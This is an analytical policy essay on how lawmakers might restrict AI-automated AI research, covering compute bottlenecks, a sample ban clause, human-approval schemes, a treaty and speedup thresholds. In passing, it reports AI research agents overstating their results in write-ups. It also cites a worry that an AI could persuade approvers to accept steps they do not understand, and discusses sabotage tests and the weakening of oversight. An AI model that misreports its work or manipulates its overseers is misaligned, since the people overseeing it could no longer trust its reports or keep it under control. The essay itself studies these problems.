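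Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. If research labour and computing are complements, AI labour alone is very unlikely to produce an intelligence explosion.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used companies' spending to estimate how easily computing can replace researchers. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers between 2014 and 2024, and a company that can easily replace people with chips should respond by buying many more chips per researcher. Across 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, the ratio of computing to staff changed by an estimated 2.58% for each 1% change in relative price. Anything above 1% means that the two are substitutes, so on this evidence a shortage of chips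 would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then counted near-full-size experiments instead of raw computing. These experiments take more computing as models grow, so a company with ten times the chips may be able to run no more of them than before. With this change, their estimate fell to about zero, which means that labour and experiments are almost perfect complements. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models.

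The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training. They took that ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used nine times as much for research as for training that year. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true one had stayed constant, but when two estimates for a single year differ this much, it's hard to believe that anyone knows whether it did. In their later paper with Cunningham, Whitfill and Wu call their earlier findings inconclusive.

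Progress may also depend on the size of training runs. In work that Tadepalli cites, researchers retrained old model designs with and without particular improvements. They accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all but 2.6-fold of it came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. If most improvements help only in ever larger runs, a company with a fixed number of chips would eventually stall. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that developers found improvements for large models because they were building large models, and that developers who were short of chips might have found different ones.

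This dispute matters less to a drafter than it might seem. If computing is the bottleneck, AI labour alone is unlikely to cause an explosion, and banning it would mainly prevent some useful research. If computing isn't the bottleneck, AI labour is the decisive input, so restricting it would matter most in the case that supporters of the restriction fear. A limit on computing for experiments would have the most effect where an explosion was already unlikely, and less where one was likely, because AI labour could partly make up for the missing chips.

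This reasoning assumes a fixed number of chips, but companies keep buying more. Better AI brings in revenue, the revenue pays for chips, and the chips train better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could in principle accelerate even if AI did none of the research. They expect it to be slower than the research loop, but a ban on research activities would not affect it.

### Coding, experiments and choices

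AI labour includes many jobs, and a ban that lists only some of them has to pick the right ones. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 40 go on coding, 40 on waiting for experiments and 20 on deciding what to try.

| | Coding | Experiments | Deciding | Total days | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Coding 10 times faster | 4 | 40 | 20 | 64 | 1.56 |
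| Deciding 10 times faster, with half the experiments | 40 | 20 | 2 | 62 | 1.61 |
| Both | 4 | 20 | 2 | 26 | 3.85 |

If AI does the coding ten times faster, the project takes 64 days. Even instant coding would leave 60 days of other work. If people do the coding and AI does the deciding, the deciding takes two days instead of 20, and the AI chooses well enough that the team needs only half the experiments. The project then takes 62 days. A ban on automated coding would not cover this slightly larger speedup.

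The example probably understates the effect of good choices, because half as many experiments should also need less code. If coding time halved too, the project would take 42 days, a speedup of 2.4. If AI decided ten times faster than people but chose no better, the team would save only 18 days, a speedup of 1.22.

Each improvement also speeds a company up more once it has the other. A team that has already automated its coding spends 40 of its 64 days waiting for experiments. Better and faster choices would cut the 64 days to 26, making the team about two and a half times as fast. Anthropic is closer to this position than to the top row of the table, since Claude already writes most of the company's code. A ban on automated coding would still slow such a company. But a drafter who listed only coding, because AI was doing so much of it in 2026, would leave the next gain, from better and faster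 choices, lawful, and that gain could be larger.

### More activity than results

Coding is easy to measure, which also makes it tempting to regulate, but the measurements are a poor guide to results. Suppose AI makes a company's coding 2.8 times as fast, a gain of 180%. If coding was a little over a third of the work, much as in the example above, total output would rise by only about 30%. A regulator who used coding speed as a proxy for progress would overestimate the gain about sixfold.

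Research can also involve a lot of activity but produce little. In the test by Owen and Bye, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 reached only 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. An inspector who counted experiments and reports would have seen a busy research programme despite these small gains.

Kirgis and colleagues ran the experiment that Salvaggio cites, which used unpublished papers. They gave the agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but the researchers who wrote the two papers rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the experiment, points out that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks with easily checked answers. Good scores on those tests may reveal little about research where nobody knows in advance what success looks like.

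One training technique and two papers make a small sample. And METR found that AI's work was probably responsible for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. So AI's activity matters, but its volume is a bad measure of how much it contributes.

### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers have their own theories about which inputs matter. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can produce any number of them. Computing power came up as a limit in 11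 interviews. Some researchers expected engineers to overcome it, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

Their answers also varied with where they worked. Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers had seen more of the latest systems, but they may also have joined because they already believed in those systems. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the interviews predate most of the automation that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026. The answers suggest that a legislature advised only by company staff would choose a different list of activities from one advised only by academics, but they don't measure what drives progress.

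Ideas and execution may not be clearly separable either. Conitzer (2026) notes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that researchers sometimes stumble on a good idea by trying many things. As an ordinary user, he asked a commercial AI system to train as large a language model as it could from scratch, without telling it how. It produced a small one, and when he asked for improvements, it tested various changes, apparently with some success. The small model was far weaker than the system that built it, and the exercise didn't show that AI can have radically new ideas. But if trying many things is often enough, then automated coding and plenty of computing power can substitute for good judgement, and a ban on automated coding might restrict the decisive input after all.

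Conitzer mainly argues that nobody has a clear framework for predicting what RSI would lead to. In October 2026 he attended an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where his working group had to list the conditions under which starting RSI would make sense. Their suggestions ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to ensuring the resulting AI would not spread through the universe on space probes. Conitzer thinks some members were picturing a much stronger version of today's AI, others an AI that acts directly in the physical world, and others an AI whose thinking people could not follow at all. He knows of no good argument for expecting one of these outcomes over the others.

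A drafter doesn't need to settle that question, because listing the activities to ban requires a theory of what speeds AI up, not of where it ends. It's harder to avoid another question the group disagreed on and was unsure about, which is whether a process would count as RSI if people only supplied hardware and approved the AI's proposals. Conitzer worries that the AI would persuade people to keep approving steps they no longer understood by arguing that the steps were safe. If he's right, a law that let AI propose research as long as a person made the final decision would exempt the activity that gave the larger speedup in the example.

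### Two ways to get the list wrong

A drafter can ban an input that contributes little to the acceleration. Suppose a law forbids AI to write or repair the code that trains new models, and experiments turn out to be the bottleneck. Crashed training jobs like the ones Claude diagnosed in two hours would again take an engineer two or three days, but AI progress would hardly slow. Safety researchers who train models would face the same delays as everyone else.

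A drafter can also miss the input that matters most. Suppose the law covers coding and running experiments, but not choosing which experiments to run. A model could make that choice each morning in a page of recommendations that the staff follow. That page would add very little to any count of AI activity, so inspectors could find the company fully compliant even if the model's advice had greatly sped up its research.

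A pointless restriction is more likely to be noticed than a missing one, which nobody has a reason to complain about. Companies will complain about the pointless restriction, and a legislature can repeal it. A longer list is less likely to miss something, but it bans more harmless work. Making the list more precise doesn't solve the problem either. A forecaster told Field and colleagues, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to prevent. A drafter who mainly fears an explosion should therefore prefer a broad restriction on AI labour in AI research to a precise list of tasks, and should expect to find out whether that restriction has missed something only by measuring how fast AI is improving.

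## Drafting a ban on activities such as automating roles

Anyone drafting a law to restrict AI labour in AI research must specify which uses of AI become illegal. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asked whether it would count as RSI if a coding agent improved a training pipeline (the software that turns data and computing power into a model). He asked the same about an agent that runs experiments and selects the best results. Without a clear definition, he wasn't sure what a ban would prohibit.

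In *Self-Improvement Without the Science Fiction*, published in his newsletter Gradient Flow, Lorica reserves the term RSI for a system that improves the process behind its own improvements. This definition is a poor legal test because nobody can tell in advance which changes will improve that process.

An activity-based ban only has to describe some work well enough for people to recognise it. If it does, the law applies before any harm, because a violation occurs when a company hands the work to AI. Inspectors can check compliance from records of who made and approved each change. Staff can also tell what is banned. An engineer whose manager tells her to let an agent run experiments unattended can see that this is illegal and report it, whereas she could not tell from her own work whether the company had broken an outcome-based ban by progressing at twice its former pace.

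### The choices

The drafter must choose which unit of work the law covers, which could be a task, a role, a whole project, or a loop in which no person makes a decision. A task such as writing training code is easy to recognise, but the drafter has to predict which tasks will matter. A ban on AI carrying out a whole project, from idea to result, wouldn't require that prediction, but a company could comply by having a person do a small part of the project, such as writing the first paragraph of the plan.

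Political statements often focus on the loop in which AI systems improve AI without people. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, proposed in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The proposal also covers building new systems of similar or greater ability. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would have the federal government track how AI systems "autonomously research and develop subsequent AI models". A government can sensibly monitor autonomy, but a ban on fully autonomous research would not have applied to any of the work that Anthropic measured in August 2026, because people supervised all of it.

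A ban on automating roles spares the drafter from listing every task, because a role groups many tasks together. It can also cover an AI system that does most of a job while a person does the rest. But the boundaries of a role are vague, which causes most of the problems discussed below.

The drafter also has to decide whom to cover. Sanders and Casar would forbid superintelligence to every "person or entity". That scope makes sense for something nobody should have, but less for an activity that people can do at home. Bouchard, in *Your AI Can Improve Itself — Or Fool You*, describes a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent using one graphics chip ran 700 experiments in two days, without human intervention, and found 20 improvements to a 630-line training program. A ban that covered everyone would make this a crime. The sample clause below therefore covers only companies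 that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's frontier AI law, SB 53. It counts their subsidiaries and contractors as part of the company.

Automated AI research can involve up to three kinds of model: the model that does the work, the small models on which researchers test ideas, and the large model that the results eventually improve. A law that banned only work done directly on large models would miss most research. The clause should therefore apply when the purpose of the work is to develop a frontier model, whatever model the experiment uses.

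The Ban RSI campaign would use a model's capability to decide whether it may do the work. Lorica discusses requiring a company to evaluate a model, or to deploy it publicly for three to nine months, before using it for research. He finds evaluation more practical, though he asks who would set the criteria. He doubts that public deployment would help, because public use may not reveal the risks of giving a model access to a company's research tools and training systems. The sample clause covers every AI system, old or new, which is simpler but stricter.

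"AI system" then needs a definition that leaves out ordinary software. *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years, includes the rule "No AIs improving other AIs" and applies it only to "found systems", meaning systems produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by programmers. A critic objected that this includes nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT. That breadth is an advantage for a ban on automated research, because the drafter wants to cover large language models.

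The last choice is the required state of mind. The sample clause applies to companies that act "knowingly", which here means knowing that an AI system was doing the work. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone expected the work to speed up AI progress. Companies might then avoid finding out, so the law should also require them to keep records and fine them for gaps, regardless of what they knew. Individual employees should face punishment only for deliberate evasion, such as falsifying those records.

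### A sample clause and eight uses

> A covered company shall not knowingly assign an AI system the work of a research engineer in developing a frontier model. That work means planning, making or testing changes to a model, or to the code or data used to train it. An AI system may assist with a step if an employee has chosen the step and approves the result before the company uses it.

The table applies this clause to eight common uses of AI.

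| Use | Does the clause prohibit it? | Should it? |
|---|---|---|
| Code completion | No | No |
| An agent that repairs a training pipeline | Only if it applies the fix without approval | No, if it only restores earlier performance |
| Automated tuning | Unclear | Only if the system rewrites the code |
| AI-written training data | Unclear | Only if AI also designs the recipe |
| AI grading of model outputs | Probably | Only if the grades decide which model to develop |
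| Distillation | Not if the new model is below the frontier | No |
| An agent that runs experiments and picks the best | No, if an employee set the goal and approves the winner | Yes |
| Safety research | Yes, if it changes how frontier models are trained | In part |

Code completion is easy. The programmer has chosen what to write and accepts or rejects each suggestion.

Repairs are harder to regulate. When an Anthropic engineer asked Claude to find out why training jobs were crashing, the work would have been legal under the clause as long as an employee approved the fix. If Claude had applied the same fix overnight without approval, it would have been illegal, which seems pointless. Even work that sounds dramatic may be ordinary maintenance. Future AGI (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-5.3-Codex as its "first model that was instrumental in creating itself", because early versions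 had helped to debug the model's own training run. The clause rightly requires approval when an agent rewrites a working pipeline to run twice as fast, since that is an improvement and not a repair. An exemption for repairs should therefore cover only changes that restore earlier performance, which engineers can measure.

Automated tuning means letting software search for good settings, such as how strongly each batch of examples changes the model. Researchers have done this for more than a decade with programs that clearly could not fill a researcher's role. The clause allows it if the "step" is the whole search, which an employee approves at the end, but not if each trial is a step. The definition in *A Narrow Path* solves this problem by excluding traditional search programs, which programmers wrote by hand. It would still cover Karpathy's agent, which edits the training code itself.

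AI-written training data is perhaps the most literal case of one model improving the next, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes it as increasingly important. No employee can approve millions of examples, but one could approve the recipe for generating them and read a sample. A research engineer's job is to design, test and revise the recipe, not to follow it, so the law should allow AI to write the examples but not to design the recipe.

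The clause goes too far in the case of AI grading. In a common kind of training, one model scores another's answers, and high-scoring answers become more likely. Each score takes effect immediately, without an employee's approval. If scoring counts as testing a change, the clause prohibits a method that Anthropic published in 2022. A better clause would prohibit AI from deciding which of two candidate models the company should keep developing.

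Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. The small model is usually weaker, so distillation doesn't advance the frontier directly. It does let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, but the clause restricts what they may do, however many there are.

The clause allows the use that supporters of a ban most want to stop, an agent that runs experiments and picks the best result. An employee chooses the step ("find a better version") in the evening, the agent tries forty versions overnight, and the employee approves the winner in the morning. The obvious amendment is to count each AI-run experiment as a separate step. The employee would then have to approve all forty, which raises the question of how much scrutiny each approval would involve.

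### Renamed jobs

A company could try to avoid the clause by abolishing the title "research engineer". This is easy to prevent by describing duties, as the clause does. American overtime rules already depend on what employees do and not on their titles.

Changes in the job itself are harder to deal with. A few years ago research engineers wrote most of their own code, and at Anthropic they now mostly direct and review Claude's. If the law defined the role as whatever research engineers currently do, each task would drop out of the definition as soon as AI took it over. The law would then permit all the automation that had already happened. The text of the law therefore has to list a fixed set of duties.

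A company could also leave one duty with someone and claim that they still held the role. The clause prevents this by using the word "or", so automating any one of planning, making or testing changes is a violation. But this turns the ban on automating a role back into a list of three broad tasks. That is probably unavoidable, because a role consists of its tasks, and the best a drafter can do is keep them broad.

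Enforcement then depends on logs that show whether a person or an AI system planned, made and tested each change. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automation in AI research, and one of them, a permission list, could help enforce the ban. The list sets out the actions that AI systems may take and the human approval each action needs. A regulator could require the list and compare it with the logs. Any AI action outside the list would be a violation, regardless of the job titles the company gave its staff.

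Other measures would help inspectors decide where to look. If a company halved its research staff and ran twice as many experiments, AI had probably taken over some jobs. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, suggests tracking how often people review each type of task, and how much computing goes to experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people. It wants companies to publish these figures voluntarily and opposes a legal mandate. A ban would need a mandate, at least for confidential reports to the regulator, because a company breaking the law would not volunteer the evidence.

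### Approval in name only

The problem is clearest in the IDAIS wording, which requires "explicit human approval and assistance" for an AI system to improve itself. A person who clicks "approve" all day and keeps the computers running arguably provides both.

Requiring approval for each experiment would not help much by itself. Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days. An employee approving them all over two eight-hour days would have had about 82 seconds for each, hardly enough to read the proposal. She could still have kept up, so the rule would barely have slowed the work.

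Approvals could also get worse over time. An employee who has approved 5,000 proposals without incident has little reason to read the next one carefully. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, and they warn that automation could weaken both. People who no longer do the work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors, while AI systems that do research faster give them more to check.

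Approval would be a meaningful check if the law capped the number of approvals per person per day, required a separate approval for each experiment, and set a computing budget for each approval. Without the budget, a company could present 400 variations as one experiment.

Suppose a company has 500 qualified staff, each of whom may approve five AI-run experiments a day, and each experiment may use up to 200 chip-hours. AI-run experiments can then use at most 500,000 chip-hours a day, equivalent to about 21,000 chips running around the clock. If the company has 200,000 chips for research, that is only about a tenth of them.

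The main strength of this limit is that it would work even if the staff approved everything, because it restricts the amount of AI-run research and not just its quality. But the numbers are arbitrary, and companies could raise the limit by hiring more approvers. The law would have to define who is qualified to be an approver. It would also have to lower the computing budget from time to time, since better methods get more research out of each chip-hour.

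A regulator could test the quality of approvals separately. Chan and colleagues suggest measuring how often a company's checks catch an AI system that researchers have told to sabotage its work. Inspectors could similarly slip flawed proposals into the approval queue, much as airport authorities send undercover staff through security with fake weapons. If employees approved most of the flawed proposals, their other approvals would be little evidence of careful review.

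None of this would catch an engineer who copies out a plan that an AI system wrote and submits it as her own. A computing budget for all experiments would limit the damage, but it would restrict human research as well. Logs of employees' conversations with AI systems would be better evidence, though a regulator that reads them would learn many trade secrets.

### Safety research and capability research

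Chan and colleagues include safety research in their description of AI research because it goes through the same stages as capability research. Their methods also overlap. Researchers interested in safety helped develop training from human feedback to make AI follow people's intentions, and the same training made chatbots good enough to sell to millions of people. So a company could label much of its ordinary research as safety research.

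Without any exemption, the law might harm safety research more than other AI research. Chan and colleagues note that safety may already be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. Banning AI assistance would slow a field that was already struggling to keep up with capabilities.

A better exemption would depend on what researchers do, not why they do it. AI systems could freely test models for dangerous behaviour, monitor other agents and study a model's internal workings, since none of these changes the model. New training methods would need separate approval, even if their purpose was safety, and the exempt work would have its own computing budget. A company that wanted to disguise capability research would then have to fit it within that budget and explain each experiment to an inspector.

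The exemption would exclude some useful work. Anthropic's agents made progress on supervising stronger models by trying new training methods, so they would have needed approval for each experiment, which might have meant hundreds of approvals over 800 hours of agent work. A regulator could allow more approvals for research that the company promised to publish, but published safety methods can also help competitors build more capable models.

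### Work outside the covered companies

A small company that the law doesn't cover could run loops like those in Karpathy's project all day and sell the improvements to a covered company. A covered company could also pay a foreign laboratory to do the work.

The law can deal with the direct cases by prohibiting covered companies from commissioning, funding or buying AI-run research that they could not legally do themselves. Records of where each improvement came from would help enforce this. The law cannot sensibly stop an engineer from using an idea she read in a published paper, even if an AI agent discovered it. A limit on computing power offers some protection, because a company with few chips can't test whether an idea works in a very large model. The amount of protection depends on how much useful research needs large experiments, which is unsettled.

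A more serious problem is that the work could move abroad. IFP says that any policy should avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries, and it warns that enforcement only in the United States could put American companies behind Chinese ones. Extending the clause to small American companies would not solve this problem.

### Howard's rule for the leading laboratory

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, proposed a rule in June 2026 that needs no definition of a role. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use that model for work on frontier AI, and everyone else would have access to it. Howard (2026) argued, "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance", and said the rule would also prevent a dangerous imbalance of power. He didn't want to slow RSI himself, but thought that anyone who did, and who had the best model, should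 start by restricting themselves.

He was responding to a rule that Anthropic had just made for its customers. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that Claude would give less effective help with requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building training pipelines or designing AI chips. Anthropic expected the rule to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Customers would not have known when they were affected. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company apologised and made the limits visible after researchers protested.

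The episode shows drafters that a company can sort requests by activity and believes it can do so without affecting most programming. But the limits applied to other people's AI research, while Anthropic kept using its best models for its own. Howard's rule would instead limit a company's use of its best models for its own AI research and let other people use them for theirs.

His claim about the frontier is wrong, though. Suppose company A's model scores 100 on some ranking and company B's scores 95. B uses A's model to build one that scores 105. B now has the top model, so B may not use it for research, but A may, and A uses it to build one that scores 110. Each new model still helps to build the next, so the loop that worries people continues, with the two companies taking turns. The rule would slow progress only if the leading company were so far ahead that nobody else could overtake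 it, even by using its model.

Howard's rule would also give companies an incentive to come second. A company could keep its best model off the public rankings and keep using it privately, so the rule would have to cover unreleased models, and a regulator would have to rank them. Howard cares about spreading power, and his rule does that better than Ban RSI's fixed line. But the fixed line would suit a drafter who wants to slow RSI better, because it doesn't move when another company takes the lead.

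### MIRI's ban on the research itself

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for over two decades, would restrict research into better AI whoever does it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar pause, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that an international technical body could authorise exceptions for narrow medical or safety purposes.

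Scher and colleagues argue that better methods would weaken these limits, as they would the Sanders–Casar pause. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three every year, so a model that now takes 10^24 operations to train would take about 4 × 10^21 after five years. By their figures, 16 H100s could then train it in about three days instead of two years, and the training would no longer even need monitoring. A single discovery could reduce the computing needed by as much as several years of ordinary progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

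The treaty would restrict research into training methods that significantly increase general capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the computing they need. It would also restrict research into training across many sites, better AI chips and better ways of making them. An international office would classify each restricted topic as either controlled, meaning that governments monitor the work, or prohibited. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

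This approach avoids several problems with the sample clause, because it applies regardless of what anyone's job is called, how carefully an employee read a proposal, or whether the idea came from a person or an AI system. It also covers small companies. To detect violations, inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. A new method would be evidence that someone had done illegal research.

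The drawback is a far broader ban, which would stop human researchers from doing work that has nothing to do with RSI. Scher and colleagues themselves call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". Words such as "significantly" and "dramatically" are as vague as the Sanders–Casar bill's "greatly accelerate". The treaty does at least let researchers ask the office in advance whether their work is legal, which matters if they could go to prison for it.

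The exception for applications could also be too wide. MIRI's favourite example is the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, which If Anyone Builds It's *Why a research ban?* credits with starting the language-model revolution. Its researchers tested the design mainly on translation between English, German and French, so under the treaty they could reasonably have described their work as research on a specific application. The office could have reclassified the work later, but other researchers would already have read the paper.

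Enforcement would rely on interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, auditors inside high-risk organisations, and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical, and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Governments could plausibly keep track of the companies' technical staff. *Why a research ban?* predicts that outlawing the publication of new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people, but it gives no evidence for the figure. A few determined researchers could still matter if a discovery needed little computing.

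AI systems that do research are a bigger problem for the treaty than human researchers. Scher and colleagues wrote that AI systems in August 2025 did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could focus on whether chips were training new models. They warned that if AI could substantially automate AI development, governments would also have to control what existing models were doing, which would be more invasive and possibly much harder. A year later, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development. Inspectors would now have to find out what the AI systems were working on, which would take much the same logs as the sample clause requires.

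## Drafting a speedup threshold

An outcome-based ban spares inspectors from finding out what a company's AI systems are working on. They only have to measure how fast its models improve and compare that with a past pace. A clause might read:

> A covered company exceeds the limit if its best model, released or not, improves over any three months at more than four times the reference pace. The reference pace is 15 points a year on the regulator's capability index. The reason for the improvement does not matter.

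The numbers are illustrations. Fifteen points a year is about what Anthropic's models gained before late 2025 on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A company would break this limit by making more than a year's worth of progress at that earlier rate in three months.

### Four speedups at one company

The clause measures overall capability. A drafter could instead measure how fast staff do a single task, how much researchers get done, or how fast training methods improve. Each of these measures gives a different number for the same company.

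Suppose AI lets a company's researchers write eight times as much code as before, the increase Anthropic reported for the second quarter of 2026. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimates the effect on their total output if they used to spend half their time coding. In the standard economic model, output rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8-fold. (If they kept doing the same work in the same proportions, it would rise only 1.8-fold, because the other half would take as long as ever. They gain more by moving to projects that use a lot of cheap code.)

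Progress in training methods also depends on computing power. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research estimates the rate of this progress as researcher speed to the power 0.55, times computing power to the power 0.45. If researchers become 2.8 times as fast and computing power stays the same, methods improve about 1.8 times as fast. Redwood also assumes that a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. Overall progress is then about 1.5 times as fast.

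| What the law measures | Speedup | Over a limit of 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Code written | 8 | Yes |
| Researcher output | 2.8 | Yes |
| Progress in training methods | 1.8 | No |
| Overall capability | 1.5 | No |

The last two rows are much less certain than they look. Redwood considers any power from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible for researchers, which would put the overall speedup between 1.2 and 1.7. Its central estimate is that researchers would have to work 5.3 times as fast to double overall progress. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, and the company estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times that gain. If a company could measure one kind of speedup and convert it into another with its own formula, it could therefore stay legal for a very long time. The law should require direct measurement of whichever kind of speedup it limits.

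Researcher output would give the earliest warning, but it is hard to define and harder to measure. Redwood points out that making every employee four times as fast is worth much more than hiring four times as many people. Employees' own estimates are unreliable. Kwa cites a METR experiment in which programmers thought AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Progress in training methods is no easier to measure, since according to Epoch AI, relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change estimates of it by close to a factor of ten.

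The remaining measure is overall capability, which is also closest to what supporters of a ban fear, but the result depends on the mix of tests. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in two months on the company's own index. When outsiders converted the score to Epoch AI's scale, the model was roughly on trend. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's. Coding and agent abilities matter most for RSI, so a regulator should probably weight its own index towards them.

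### The old pace

The length of task that AI can complete has historically doubled about every seven months, but about every 3.5 months since 2024, as Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. A company whose models still double their task length every 3.5 months is progressing twice as fast as the historical baseline, but no faster than the recent one. A limit of four times the baseline pace would allow a doubling about every seven and a half weeks under the historical baseline and about every four weeks under the recent one.

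Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A baseline that starts in 2024 counts that speedup as normal progress. That choice makes sense if the law is meant to detect AI speeding up its own development, because people did most of the work on the early reasoning models. An earlier baseline, from when progress was slower, is better if the law is meant to give society time to adapt.

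The baseline should also stay fixed. Suppose the law compared each year's pace of AI progress with the previous year's, and the pace doubled every year. The ratio would always be two, so it would never reach a fourfold limit, even though progress after five years would be 32 times as fast as at the start.

The reference pace should describe the best models in the whole field rather than each company's own past. A company that catches up quickly isn't necessarily doing anything its rivals haven't already done. Todd suggests, for example, that Anthropic had been behind on the index and may partly have been catching up. A new company also has no past to use as a baseline.

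The drafter must then choose how long a speedup has to last. New models arrive every few months, so one unusually good model can dominate a short measurement window. When Anthropic fitted trends to its scores in April 2026, the estimated speedup was 1.9-fold if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.3-fold if it began one model later. Only the second estimate would exceed a fourfold limit. A year-long window would smooth out such jumps but delay the finding by months.

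### Chips, causes and rivals

A speedup threshold that excludes progress from buying more chips could miss part of the acceleration, though the exclusion seems natural in a law aimed at RSI. Anthropic's test for a doubling leaves out growth in computing power. Kwa calculates that if computing grew eightfold in two years and researchers became 3.5 times as productive, research would run 5.1 times as fast by the time AI's contribution reached a doubling. Actual progress would speed up by less than that because improvements get harder to find, but the extra chips would still contribute to the speedup.

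Subtracting them correctly is also hard. Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, a memory-saving method that researchers introduced in 2019. It did little for the small models of the time but became very useful in large ones. When a company adopts it in a bigger model, much of the gain requires both the method and the chips, so there is no correct way to divide the gain between them.

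A simpler rule would count all progress, including gains from additional chips. Companies were already buying more chips each year during any recent baseline period, so the baseline pace includes those gains. A company that keeps increasing its purchases at the same rate would not use up any of its allowed speedup by doing so.

Requiring proof that AI caused the speedup would create a bigger loophole. METR thinks AI may account for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, but Tadepalli (2026) puts the share below half in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. He argues that as AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, and that this extra computing power explains much of the gain.

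Suppose a company is moving at 2.5 times its old pace and the law limits AI's contribution to a doubling. The company would be over the limit if AI caused 80% of the increase, which alone would bring the pace to 2.2 times the old one, but within the limit if AI caused 45%, which would bring it to 1.7 times. Lawyers could also argue for years about whether AI "caused" a purchase of chips that the company made because of AI. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research and said that it couldn't publish the details. The attribution may well be correct, but a law that depended on such claims would rely on evidence only the company and a few reviewers could see.

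A speedup limit applied to each company separately could miss fast progress by several companies combined. Suppose two companies take turns building the best model, and each advances the frontier at twice the old pace. Together they advance it at four times the old pace, but if the law counts only gains beyond the previous best model, neither has broken a fourfold limit. If the law counted all gains, it would also punish companies for catching up. A limit on the whole field solves this, but then a company can face an order because of its rivals' work. That would be unfair as a punishment but is reasonable as a safety duty. Airlines accept a similar duty when a regulator grounds every aircraft of one type after another airline's crash.

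### The arguments for and against

The main argument for a speedup threshold is that it works even if nobody knows what drives AI progress. It would cover a speedup that came from a model's daily page of recommendations, which a list of banned activities might omit. It would also permit any harmless automation. Claude could repair crashed training jobs overnight without anyone's approval, and a company could hand every engineer's job to AI, provided that its models didn't improve too fast. A company couldn't evade the threshold by renaming jobs or hiring people to click "approve". Buying ideas from a small laboratory abroad wouldn't work either, because the improvement would show up in the company's own models.

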